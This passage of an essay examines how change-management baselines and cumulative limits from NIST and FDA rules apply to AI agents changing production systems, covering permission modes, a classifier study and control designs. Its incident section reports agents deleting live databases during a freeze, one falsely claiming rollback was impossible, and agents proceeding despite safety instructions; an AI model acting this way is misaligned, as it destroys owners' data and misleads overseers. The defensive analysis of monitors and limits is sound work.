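*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, catalogues the controls that federal agencies use to protect their systems. The two that deal most directly with baselines and changes are CM-2 and CM-3. CM-2 requires an organization to keep a current baseline configuration and to review and update it at intervals the organization chooses, in circumstances it chooses, and whenever it installs or upgrades components, according to *CM* on CSF Tools, a website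 that reproduces the catalogue. CM-3 requires an organization to decide which types of change to control, consider the security and privacy effects of each change, and keep records, according to CSF Tools' *CM-3*. CM-2 applies to all federal systems, but CM-3 applies only to those where a failure would have a moderate or high impact.

NIST's more detailed *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, last updated in 2019, lets pre-approved changes skip this analysis. Staff note on the request that the change is pre-approved and make it "without further analysis or approval". They may still have to update the baseline. If they do, the new baseline replaces the old one, which the guide describes as "no longer valid". Monitoring later checks that the system matches the current baseline.

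If a company followed those steps for all 40 added servers, no scan would report a discrepancy, as with the drift detector. The baseline in this sense is the latest approved record, and approving a template in advance is enough to change it. A limit on cumulative change needs a baseline that changes only when someone reviews the accumulated result.

The guide tells organizations to keep old baselines for rollback and audits, so the list of five servers should still exist. It also warns that a system may need fresh authorization after significant changes, but it doesn't explain how to tell when many small changes have become significant. CM-2 lets organizations specify which circumstances require a review, so an organization could write "when the system differs from the last reviewed configuration by more than 10 entries". NIST's controls therefore allow a cumulative limit but don't require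 one. None of the three controls NIST added in August 2025 is about configuration management.

### How medical-device rules handle accumulation

Medical device makers in the United States have to explicitly consider the combined effect of their changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance before selling a version with a major change in intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

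FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare a device with its most recently cleared version every time they change it. If the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold for a new submission, they should make one, even if the latest change is trivial. They should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. A new submission should also describe earlier changes that didn't need one, if the original submission would have covered such details, so reviewers can see how the device has changed since they last examined it.

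Suppose the FDA clears a heart monitor whose alarm sounds within 10 seconds of a dangerous rhythm, and each software update then adds two seconds to the delay. If an extra five seconds could seriously harm a patient, the third update crosses the threshold, because the alarm is now six seconds slower than in the cleared version, though only two seconds slower than after the previous update.

This limit depends on the effect of the changes, not their number, so one edit can cross it while 100 spelling corrections don't. That is more sensible than counting entries but harder to automate. The manufacturer also makes the first judgment, and it has an interest in avoiding a submission. The guidance isn't binding, although the regulation behind it is. The FDA's method also has the reset problem, because each clearance becomes the next point of comparison. The delay could keep growing by six seconds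 at a time unless the FDA's reviewers objected.

The FDA guidance also notes that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics can't determine how likely they are. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. Rogers' old algorithm took nearly the opposite approach by counting earlier successes in a change's favor.

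The FDA can also approve changes in advance. A law of December 2022 lets it authorize a predetermined change control plan, under which a manufacturer can later make specified changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. A plan includes a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version only if it reaches an accuracy set in advance.

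Such a plan closely resembles a change template, but it covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission, whereas a standard change is supposed to be low-risk. The penalties are also much heavier. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA will generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court order.

When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with one that has a plan, the manufacturer must by law use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The modified version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

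Copying the whole system would be far too slow for a bank that makes 35,000 changes a year, and the guidance gives no figures on how much harm the comparison prevents. But an IT department could adopt the principle with little effort by keeping a baseline separate from its record of what is running. A standard change would update the record of what is running, and only a review would update the baseline.

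## How do AI agents get permission to change production systems?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing configuration. A standard change has an approved template, but an agent often has no equivalent. What it can change depends on the account it uses, the rules in its settings, and whether a person or a program stops a command. During 2026, some decisions about whether to allow a command moved from people to programs, partly because people were approving almost everything.

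### From read-only access to automatic approval

The safest way to have an agent investigate a problem, such as a slow payment database, is to give it read-only access, which lets it examine logs and settings but change nothing. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, sells an operations agent that works this way by default. It can trace an incident to the deployment that caused it and recommend a fix, which a person has to approve. The agent also has its own identity with limited access, so it doesn't inherit an engineer's full permissions.

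Coding agents usually have more freedom. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users can change this with rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule requires a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command.

An allow rule is a little like a standard change, and it can be too broad, like a firewall template that accepts any address. A rule that permits one command for checking the database's status is narrow, but a rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, including deleting the database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed every program in a language such as Python. If these are also percentages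 of all active users, as the totals suggest, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had one that allowed almost anything.

Users can also have the agent write a plan and wait for approval before starting. For the slow database, the plan might be to add an index, which speeds up searches, and then rerun the slowest queries. One decision then covers the whole job, much as it does for a normal change.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans have started in "auto mode". A classifier, software that sorts actions by risk, checks what the agent is about to do and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The user's rules still apply first, except that auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for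 approval. Companies can add actions that the classifier must never approve. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Some users turn the checks off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

People make far fewer decisions in auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But the classifier can make mistakes. When it was first released, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intention was unclear or it didn't know enough about the environment. For example, it might not know that a database called "db-2" is the one customers use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

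None of these modes changes what the agent's account can do. If an engineer's password can delete the payment database and the agent uses that password, only the prompts, rules and classifier prevent a deletion. Separate credentials add a limit that holds even when the other checks fail. For example, Vercel now offers short-lived tokens that give an agent access to one service for a specific purpose, in place of passwords that work indefinitely.

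### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, just as it doesn't for change advisory boards.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they evidently engage more with plans than with single commands. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because someone may reject a plan for a reason unrelated to safety, such as where it puts a button.

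A better measure comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They gave the same commands to the classifier. Anthropic's totals imply the following results.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
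|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 943 in total. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer perhaps because those commands also looked harmless to people.

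The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose command could stop the payroll. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It didn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, which matters because software that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

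Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

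The experiment is good evidence that asking people to approve every command protects them poorly. It doesn't show that they would do as badly when reviewing one production change a day, with time to read it and responsibility for the result. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes in person makes sense only if people review them more carefully than they do ordinary prompts.

### One fix, from alert to deployment

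LaunchDarkly, which sells software for controlling releases, uses three agents to handle alerts about its own systems. Their work ends at a pull request, a proposal to add a set of edits to the main copy of the code. Accepting the proposal is called merging. LaunchDarkly's *Building a self-driving ops triage loop* describes the steps up to the pull request, and the last row below shows what usually has to follow.

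| Step | Who does the work | Who decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the alert and write a plan | Triage agent | The same agent, if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real and fixable |
| Check the plan against the evidence | Validator agent | The validator, which can approve, rewrite or reject the plan; rejected plans go to a person |
| Edit the code and open a pull request | Implementation agent | No separate decision |
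| Review the pull request | The engineer on call | The engineer |
| Merge and deploy | Usually an automated pipeline | Depends on the company |

In the routine case, an agent approves the plan and the work is finished before an engineer reviews it. That review is the first time a person decides anything about this particular fix, whereas a change advisory board would normally approve a change before work starts. If the engineer rejects the fix, little is wasted because the agents cost little to run.

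Having agents diagnose a problem and propose the fix can make the engineer's review harder. Suppose an application keeps running out of memory, and the agents propose doubling its memory limit. The engineer sees a one-line edit that is obviously valid, but would have to repeat much of the triage agent's investigation to find out whether the real fault is a leak that will fill the extra memory too. The validator agent is meant to catch such mistakes, but two agents built on similar models may miss the same ones, as two teammates can.

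If a company deploys merged code automatically, the engineer's approval is also the last human decision. Tests and gradual rollout then determine whether the fix reaches every customer.

This route covers only changes that go through a pull request. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that configuration, data or automation triggered several of the worst recent outages, and that the fastest ways to change a live system often get the least review. An agent with credentials to edit live settings directly would bypass the on-call engineer.

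### How much change agents make

How agents get permission depends on what counts as an agent's change. In June 2026, Vercel said that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. According to paddo, Vercel's chief executive put total deployments at about six million a day. But that total includes previews, temporary copies of a site that developers look at before release. Agents create many previews, so their share of production changes could be much smaller. Vercel also sells services for agents, so it has a reason to present them as the main way people deploy software.

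Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found a much lower figure in records from 22,000 developers up to March. Agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests without a person starting the work. In the same data, developers accepted 60% of the code that AI generated, and AI agents reviewed a quarter of all pull requests. AI was writing a lot of code, but a person had nearly always asked for it. Faros' figures are a few months older than Vercel's and cover a different group, which could explain some of the gap.

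The number of code changes has grown quickly at companies that use AI heavily. Anthropic merged about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows closer to 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September, so the higher figure may describe the busiest days. Many of these changes probably affect research code rather than anything customers use. Even so, spending one minute reviewing each of 30,000 changes would take 500 hours a day, the full working time of more than 60 people.

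When Spotify's monthly merges more than doubled, the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), based on 28 million runs of automated builds and tests, found that teams were writing far more code but fewer changes were reaching production.

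### Are more changes failing?

Two vendors' reports suggest that failures have risen with AI use, but neither can establish the cause. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 managers at US organizations that use AI to develop software. At review, 94% rated AI-written code higher in quality than human code, while 78% reported more production incidents over the past year. Paddo attributes those incidents to AI code, but the survey question appears to have covered all incidents. A company that doubles its releases will probably have more incidents even if each release is as safe as before.

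In the same survey, 62% of managers said their teams often or always ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. The report concludes that companies need to monitor their live systems, and New Relic sells software for this. Every respondent had a say in buying software.

Faros used records instead of opinions, comparing each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest. Pull requests merged without human or AI review rose by a relative 31.3%. If Faros measured the share of pull requests that went unreviewed, a share of 10% would have risen to about 13%. If it counted them instead, the same 10% would have risen to only about 11.3%, because merges per developer also rose by 16%.

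Faros' figures for incidents are more alarming but harder to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 243% and monthly incidents by 58%. Both could be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which doesn't fit the rise in merges per developer. The two figures probably come from different groups of companies, since Faros included any measure for which it had data from at least six companies. Incidents may have risen, but the size of the increase is doubtful. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it too benefits if managers are worried.

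None of these vendors tracks individual changes from review to any later failure, so their data can't show whether unreviewed changes fail more often than reviewed ones, or whether agents' changes fail more often than people's.

DORA's surveys are a useful comparison because they cover several years and DORA doesn't sell a review tool, although its parent, Google, sells AI. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). Stability is DORA's term for how rarely changes fail and need repair. Google Cloud (2025) reported that in the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI adoption was associated with more software delivered but still with lower stability.

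DORA's explanation is that AI increases the number of changes and exposes weaknesses in testing and other controls. If so, teams with strong controls should suffer less. Faros disputes this because it found the same deterioration at organizations that were performing well before they adopted AI. Faros' records are probably more reliable than survey answers about failures, but DORA's sample is much broader, and Faros' customers may not be typical. If Faros is right, good existing practices may not be enough to prevent the deterioration.

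DORA's 2025 survey provides less information about agents than about AI that helps people write code. Technology journalist Jennifer Riggins, interviewed in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), notes that 61% of respondents had never interacted with an agent. DORA won't publish an update in 2026 because it has stopped its annual survey, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026).

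DORA published a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), the report models the change fail rate rising from 5% to 6% after adoption. Because the higher rate applies to more changes, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would go from five failures to 12. The post also attributes to DORA a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Those figures match Faros' so closely that they are probably the same data, not independent confirmation.

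### When agents damaged live systems

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and promising a mode in which the agent could only plan.

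In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the disruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of mainland China. It blamed user error, because the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Kiro normally requests authorization before it acts.

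Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The permissions were too broad, and an agent used them to do something drastic that an engineer might not have done. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. In March the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business would also require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of that report.

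More cases followed in 2026. Ardan Labs' *AI Agents in Production* (2026) summarizes 33 public reports of agents damaging live systems, collected by the backup company Eon. One agent deleted 87 database tables after a configuration pointed it to a live database. Another deleted more than 35,000 customer messages and more than 35,000 transactions during a cleanup.

| Case | What the agent was able to do | Rule that would probably have prevented the damage |
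|---|---|---|
| Replit | Delete a live database during a freeze | No access to production from development work |
| AWS | Delete and recreate a live environment with an engineer's access | A second person's approval for production access |
| 87 tables | Delete tables in whichever database the configuration named | Test credentials that don't work on live databases |
| Messages and transactions | Delete tens of thousands of live records in one task | A person's approval for large deletions |

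The last two rules are guesses based on brief descriptions. The 33 cases can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because the people affected reported 29 of them and 18 came from the public issue tracker of a single coding tool. Eon sells backups, so it has an interest in stories about lost data. Of the 17 cases with a known outcome, the owners fully recovered in seven, partly recovered in four and didn't recover in six.

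In at least seven of Eon's cases, the agent went ahead despite written safety instructions or settings. The classifier in Claude Code is meant to stop such actions before they run, and Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices. In one, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. In another, Claude chose a role with full administrative control while setting up read-only access to billing records. The classifier blocked both actions. Anthropic picked these examples, so they show that the classifier can work but not how often it fails.

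Organizations with formal AI policies don't always follow them when a deployment is urgent. Ardan Labs cites an EY survey of 202 senior AI executives in which 98% reported formal policies for governing AI, but 47% said their organization had failed to apply its own process during an urgent deployment.

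## Which parts of the standard-change model work for AI agents?

Most of the controls around a standard change work for AI agents, and some work better than they do for people because software can enforce them on every action. The reason for approving the change in advance is weaker for agents. An organization trusts a standard change because staff have followed the same steps many times without trouble, but an agent may choose different steps each time, and a model update can change how it chooses.

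### A short catalogue and an outside check

A catalogue of narrowly defined actions works well for agents. DevToCash's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for DevOps AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can propose only three kinds of action: changing how many copies of a program run, restarting it, or returning it to an earlier release. The agent submits each proposal on a form and has no passwords for making changes itself. A separate program, the executor, holds the passwords, accepts only listed actions and never communicates with the AI model. This agent therefore can't act outside the catalogue, whereas an engineer with administrator access can ignore a change template.

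The form matters because free text can contain any number of steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent writes a script and the system runs it as one action, rules that examine each action can't detect violations inside the script. A template that let an agent run any maintenance script would therefore barely limit what the agent could do.

Withdrawing approval after a failure is also easier with agents. The executor can suspend a template for every agent within seconds, whereas a change advisory board might not discuss a failed procedure until its next meeting.

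Baselines and drift checks carry over too, provided that the agent doesn't do the checking. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. The database makes the change and reports success, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. An agent reporting on its own work might have described only the change it requested. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the change open, compares everything that changed with what the application approved, and cancels everything if the two differ. On 12 business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped the faulty ones in all 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch can't hold every change open, though. Once a payment request has gone to another company, for example, it can only record the result and stop later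 steps.

### What a good record shows about an agent

Vendors often recommend letting agents earn their permissions. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), Andrew Lee of NeuBird, which sells operations agents, calls this "earned autonomy". An agent might start by only investigating alerts and later get permission to restart a service. Agents' speed seems to help them build a track record. It takes 299 successes in a row to show that a failure rate is probably below 1%. A monthly job would need about 25 years to reach that number, but an agent that acts 200 times a day would need only a day and a half.

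Those successes are good evidence only if the agent keeps doing the same thing. Restarting one program from a fixed form is roughly the same job each time, but an agent told to "fix the slow database" might add an index on Monday and delete old records on Tuesday. The runs also share one model and its blind spots, so 299 of them are weaker evidence than 299 independent trials.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that each model update can alter how reliable an agent is, and that even a small edit to its instructions can alter its behaviour. An average score can hide a decline on one type of task. Suppose a company tests a new model on 900 restarts and 100 requests for database access. Success on restarts rises from 95% to 98%, while success on access requests falls from 99% to 90%. The overall rate rises from 95.4% to 97.2%, even though the agent now gets 10 access requests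 wrong instead of 1.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) addresses this problem by testing each kind of task separately and keeping the old model unless the evidence for the new one is good enough. For operations agents, that would mean treating a model update as a normal change and testing the new model on every template before using it on a live system. An agent's speed helps here, because it can repeat a few hundred restarts on a test system in an afternoon. The seven technology leaders in Murphy (2026), *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, expressed similar views.

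Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, turn the same concern into two rules. First, when people grant a permission, they list the changes under which it stays valid. Any unlisted change suspends it, whether that is a new model, a new tool, or a move from testing code to deploying it. Second, they set a ceiling on what the agent may do. A good record can widen the agent's active permissions within that ceiling but can't raise it, partly because the agent may have produced the record itself. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if an outside monitor controls every protected action and correctly identifies its effects. They didn't test how often real monitors do this.

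### Harmless actions, harmful combinations

A template describes one kind of action, but an agent can combine several in ways the template's author never considered. In the simplest case, the combined total breaks a limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes three $90 purchases in a day, each within the rules, and exceeds its daily limit. Software can catch this by keeping a running total.

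Combinations of different actions are harder to catch. An agent might be allowed to read payment records for a report and to email files to a supplier. Using both permissions together could send customers' card details outside the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that a monitor can recognize such violations only by relating the proposed action to earlier ones.

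In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a rule on recorded agent runs that required a person's approval for any action that could send data to an unapproved destination after the agent had read data. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before every write. It added nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced in 1,209 harmless runs. The result is promising but narrow, because the runs came from one older model and all 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

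Someone also has to decide which template an action belongs to. If the agent decides, its classifications lack the independent check that government representatives once made on those of defence contractors. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) has a trusted registry assign the type, and deducts from the budget at the highest matching rate for any action the registry can't identify.

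The registry's ratings can still be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools by how easily someone could undo their effects. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. People within an organization will probably disagree about such ratings too.

### How speed changes the problem

An agent that makes 200 changes a day makes 73,000 a year, about twice as many as the average firm in the FCA's sample. At that sample's failure rate of 1.6%, about three changes a day would cause an incident. In the earlier example, staff took two years to give 40 more servers access to the payment database. An agent that handled 18 such requests a day would finish in less than two and a half days, quite possibly before the board next met, and a yearly review of the template would come far too late.

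Nobody has a reliable failure rate for agents' changes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that every report on operations agents in production came from the company that built the agent. Benchmarks suggest agents struggle under heavy workloads. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test with overlapping faults and noisy alerts, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often found the fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load grew.

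### One day with 200 actions

Suppose three agents look after a company's payment systems and together propose 200 actions in a day. The payment database starts with its reviewed list of five servers. As before, the cumulative limit is ten differences from the last review, and the ceiling is 20 servers.

| Proposed action | Number | Rule | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a program | 120 | At most five restarts per program per day; stop after a failure | 1 |
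| Change how many copies of a program run | 58 | Between 2 and 10 copies | 0 |
| Let one more internal server read the payment database | 18 | Limit of ten differences, ceiling of 20 servers | 2 |
| Anything without a template | 4 | A person approves each one | 4 |
| Total | 200 | | 7 |

The first ten access requests go through and bring the total to 15 servers. The eleventh goes to a person, who sees something like this:

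```
Payment database: servers with access
Last reviewed:   5
Now:             15
If approved:     16  (11 added, 0 removed)
Ceiling:         20
Requested by:    agent A 4, agent B 4, agent C 3
Used so far:     4 of the 10 servers already added
```

The last line is perhaps the most useful, because six of the new servers haven't yet connected to the database. If the reviewer approves all 11 anyway, the new baseline becomes 16, and four more requests bring the total to 20. The last three would exceed the ceiling, so they wait for whoever is responsible for the payment data, who can answer them together.

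The limit has to apply to the agents' combined requests. Each agent made six access requests, so a separate limit of ten per agent would never have triggered a review. The count also has to be kept outside the agents. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure tracks several limits of this kind, which the agents can't negotiate. Two agents might request the last place under the limit at the same moment, so the executor should reserve a place before it acts and release it if the action fails.

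Restarts don't change the configuration, so comparing the system with its baseline would never show that an agent had made too many of them. Restarts therefore have their own cap. Without it, an agent could keep a program with a memory leak running all day by restarting it, and nobody would learn that the program needed repair.

Suppose the 90th restart leaves a program down for more than five minutes. The executor suspends the restart template for all three agents, since they may run on the same model and repeat the mistake. An engineer decides when to let the agents restart programs again. In the meantime, approved engineers can restart programs.

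Approving all 200 actions at two minutes each would have taken people six hours and 40 minutes. With only seven decisions to make, they could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in under two hours. In return, the company accepts that ten servers can gain access to payment data before anyone checks, and it can lower that limit if ten is too many.

A simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler supports keeping one shared account. In it, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. When a supplier's prices jumped, many agents bought at once. When each order was checked separately, the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. Deducting each order from a shared budget before it went out kept every run within the limit.

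The simulation also included a stop rule that halted purchases once losses reached the limit. Losses ended 3% over the limit when information about them was immediate, but reached 2.2 times the limit when it was delayed. A stop rule is therefore useful alongside a cumulative limit but works poorly in place of one.

But the shared budget blocked 86% of the orders in the sudden rush, some of which may have been good purchases. It also depended on correct estimates of how much each order could lose, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard as the main unsolved problem. Counting servers has the same weakness, because a server that reads card numbers counts the same as one that reads daily totals.

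### Approve actions, approve classes, or rely on undo?

People who want a person to approve each consequential action don't have to defend 200 approvals a day. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, with a different rule for each:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a log | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
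| Compensable | Creating a database table that someone can later remove | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

Under that scheme, a person would approve all 18 access requests. If restarts and capacity changes kept their templates, there would be 23 decisions to make that day, which one engineer could manage. The engineer knows things the agent may not, such as the company's plan to retire the database next week, and is accountable for the decision. DevToCash adds that the engineer should see the actual change instead of the agent's description of it, and that an approval should expire after five minutes so that it isn't used after conditions change.

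This position is reasonable, and probably right for the riskiest actions, but it becomes harder to defend as the number of requests grows. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven, and they did worse as the session went on. A person who approves servers one at a time can also lose track of the total unless every request shows it.

Approving classes of changes with limits uses people's time where they can add the most. They decide in advance what an agent may do, then review again once the combined effect of its changes is large enough to warrant it. Routine restarts can run without anyone awake to approve them. The main objection is that limits only cover what someone thought to count. If the template's author forgot that a server could gain new permissions while staying on the list, even a carefully kept count would miss it.

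One reason to rely on undo is that people aren't very good at predicting how complicated systems will react. A company can test whether an action is reversible, and it doesn't have to trust the agent's judgment to do so. If reversal is quick and complete, a mistake wastes a few minutes, while waiting for approval during an outage might take hours. Easy rollback was more valuable than a long record of success for the same reason. Being able to undo changes would also have the important benefit of letting agents try several repairs.

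### How good is an agent's undo?

The best-known attempt is STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents that repair cloud systems. Before a repair, it records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after, using a score based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

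On 13 repair problems, STRATUS solved nine when it could undo a failed attempt and try again, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had a single attempt. The test is small, but the difference is large and makes sense, because a failed repair can make the next one harder. The results on a second set of 18 problems are less convincing. STRATUS solved nine, but in eight problems it relied on restarting programs, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work on real faults.

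STRATUS guarantees that a completed or reversed repair won't leave the severity score higher than at the start, but the score can rise during the repair. In one of the researchers' examples, it goes from 15 to 24 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers would experience the system at 30, even though other agents never see it in that state.

The guarantee also covers only what the score measures, so undoing changes that fail a check doesn't limit increases in access that the check misses. If a repair gave 40 more servers access to the payment database without triggering an alert or causing a machine to fail, the score wouldn't rise and STRATUS would keep the change.

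STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time and assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Both conditions are hard to meet in a busy company. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) studied agents working in parallel. In one coding task, this cut the time by about 40%, but some agents overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another had removed. Once the plan accounted for those conflicts, the agents succeeded and still finished 1.23 times as fast as when they worked one after another.

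Undoing a change exactly can still do harm if someone has worked on the system since. In eight tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, another change followed, and the software then restored the saved copy, which erased the later work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs and stopped for a person when they were on the same line. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone then added a row. Removing the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the row. A check that only compares the system with its state before the change would pass both rollbacks.

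Agents may also not know whether an action happened. For example, if an agent requests a $1,200 subscription payment and the connection drops after the payment goes through but before the reply arrives, trying again makes the customer pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from faults in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Simple retries duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Giving each request a unique number solved the problem completely for the three services that checked the number, but had no effect on services that ignored it. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between completing normal tasks and recovering from faults.

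Reports from real use are discouraging too. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 50 agent systems and found 128 public reports of someone using a recovery feature in practice. Only 19 described a full recovery, and rollback fully worked in one of the 15 reports that involved it. Most of the reports were complaints on software issue trackers, where people seldom report that undo worked, so these figures aren't failure rates. More telling, none of the 38 systems in practical use had a built-in way to offset an agent's actions in outside systems, such as refunding a payment. Researchers have built such features, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the offsetting action can itself fail.

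Some effects also can't be undone. Removing a server from the firewall takes a minute, but it doesn't retrieve the card numbers that the server has already copied. So "rollback is proven" has to mean that someone has tested the reversal on a system that other people were changing, and that nothing important left the system in the meantime. Few of the actions that people worry about meet that standard. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security agent, therefore lets the agent act alone only when the step is reversible, such as isolating an email, and requires a person's approval before it wipes data.

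Within those limits, it is sensible to let agents act freely. An agent probably doesn't need anyone's permission to restart a program or change how many copies of it are running, as long as something other than the agent counts how often it does so. A cumulative limit is useful for changes that stay in place without causing a fault, because undo can't control how they build up.

### When agents review other agents

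If people can't check 200 actions, another agent could. Agents already review many code changes, and they don't get tired. But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about what the working agents learn from those reviews.

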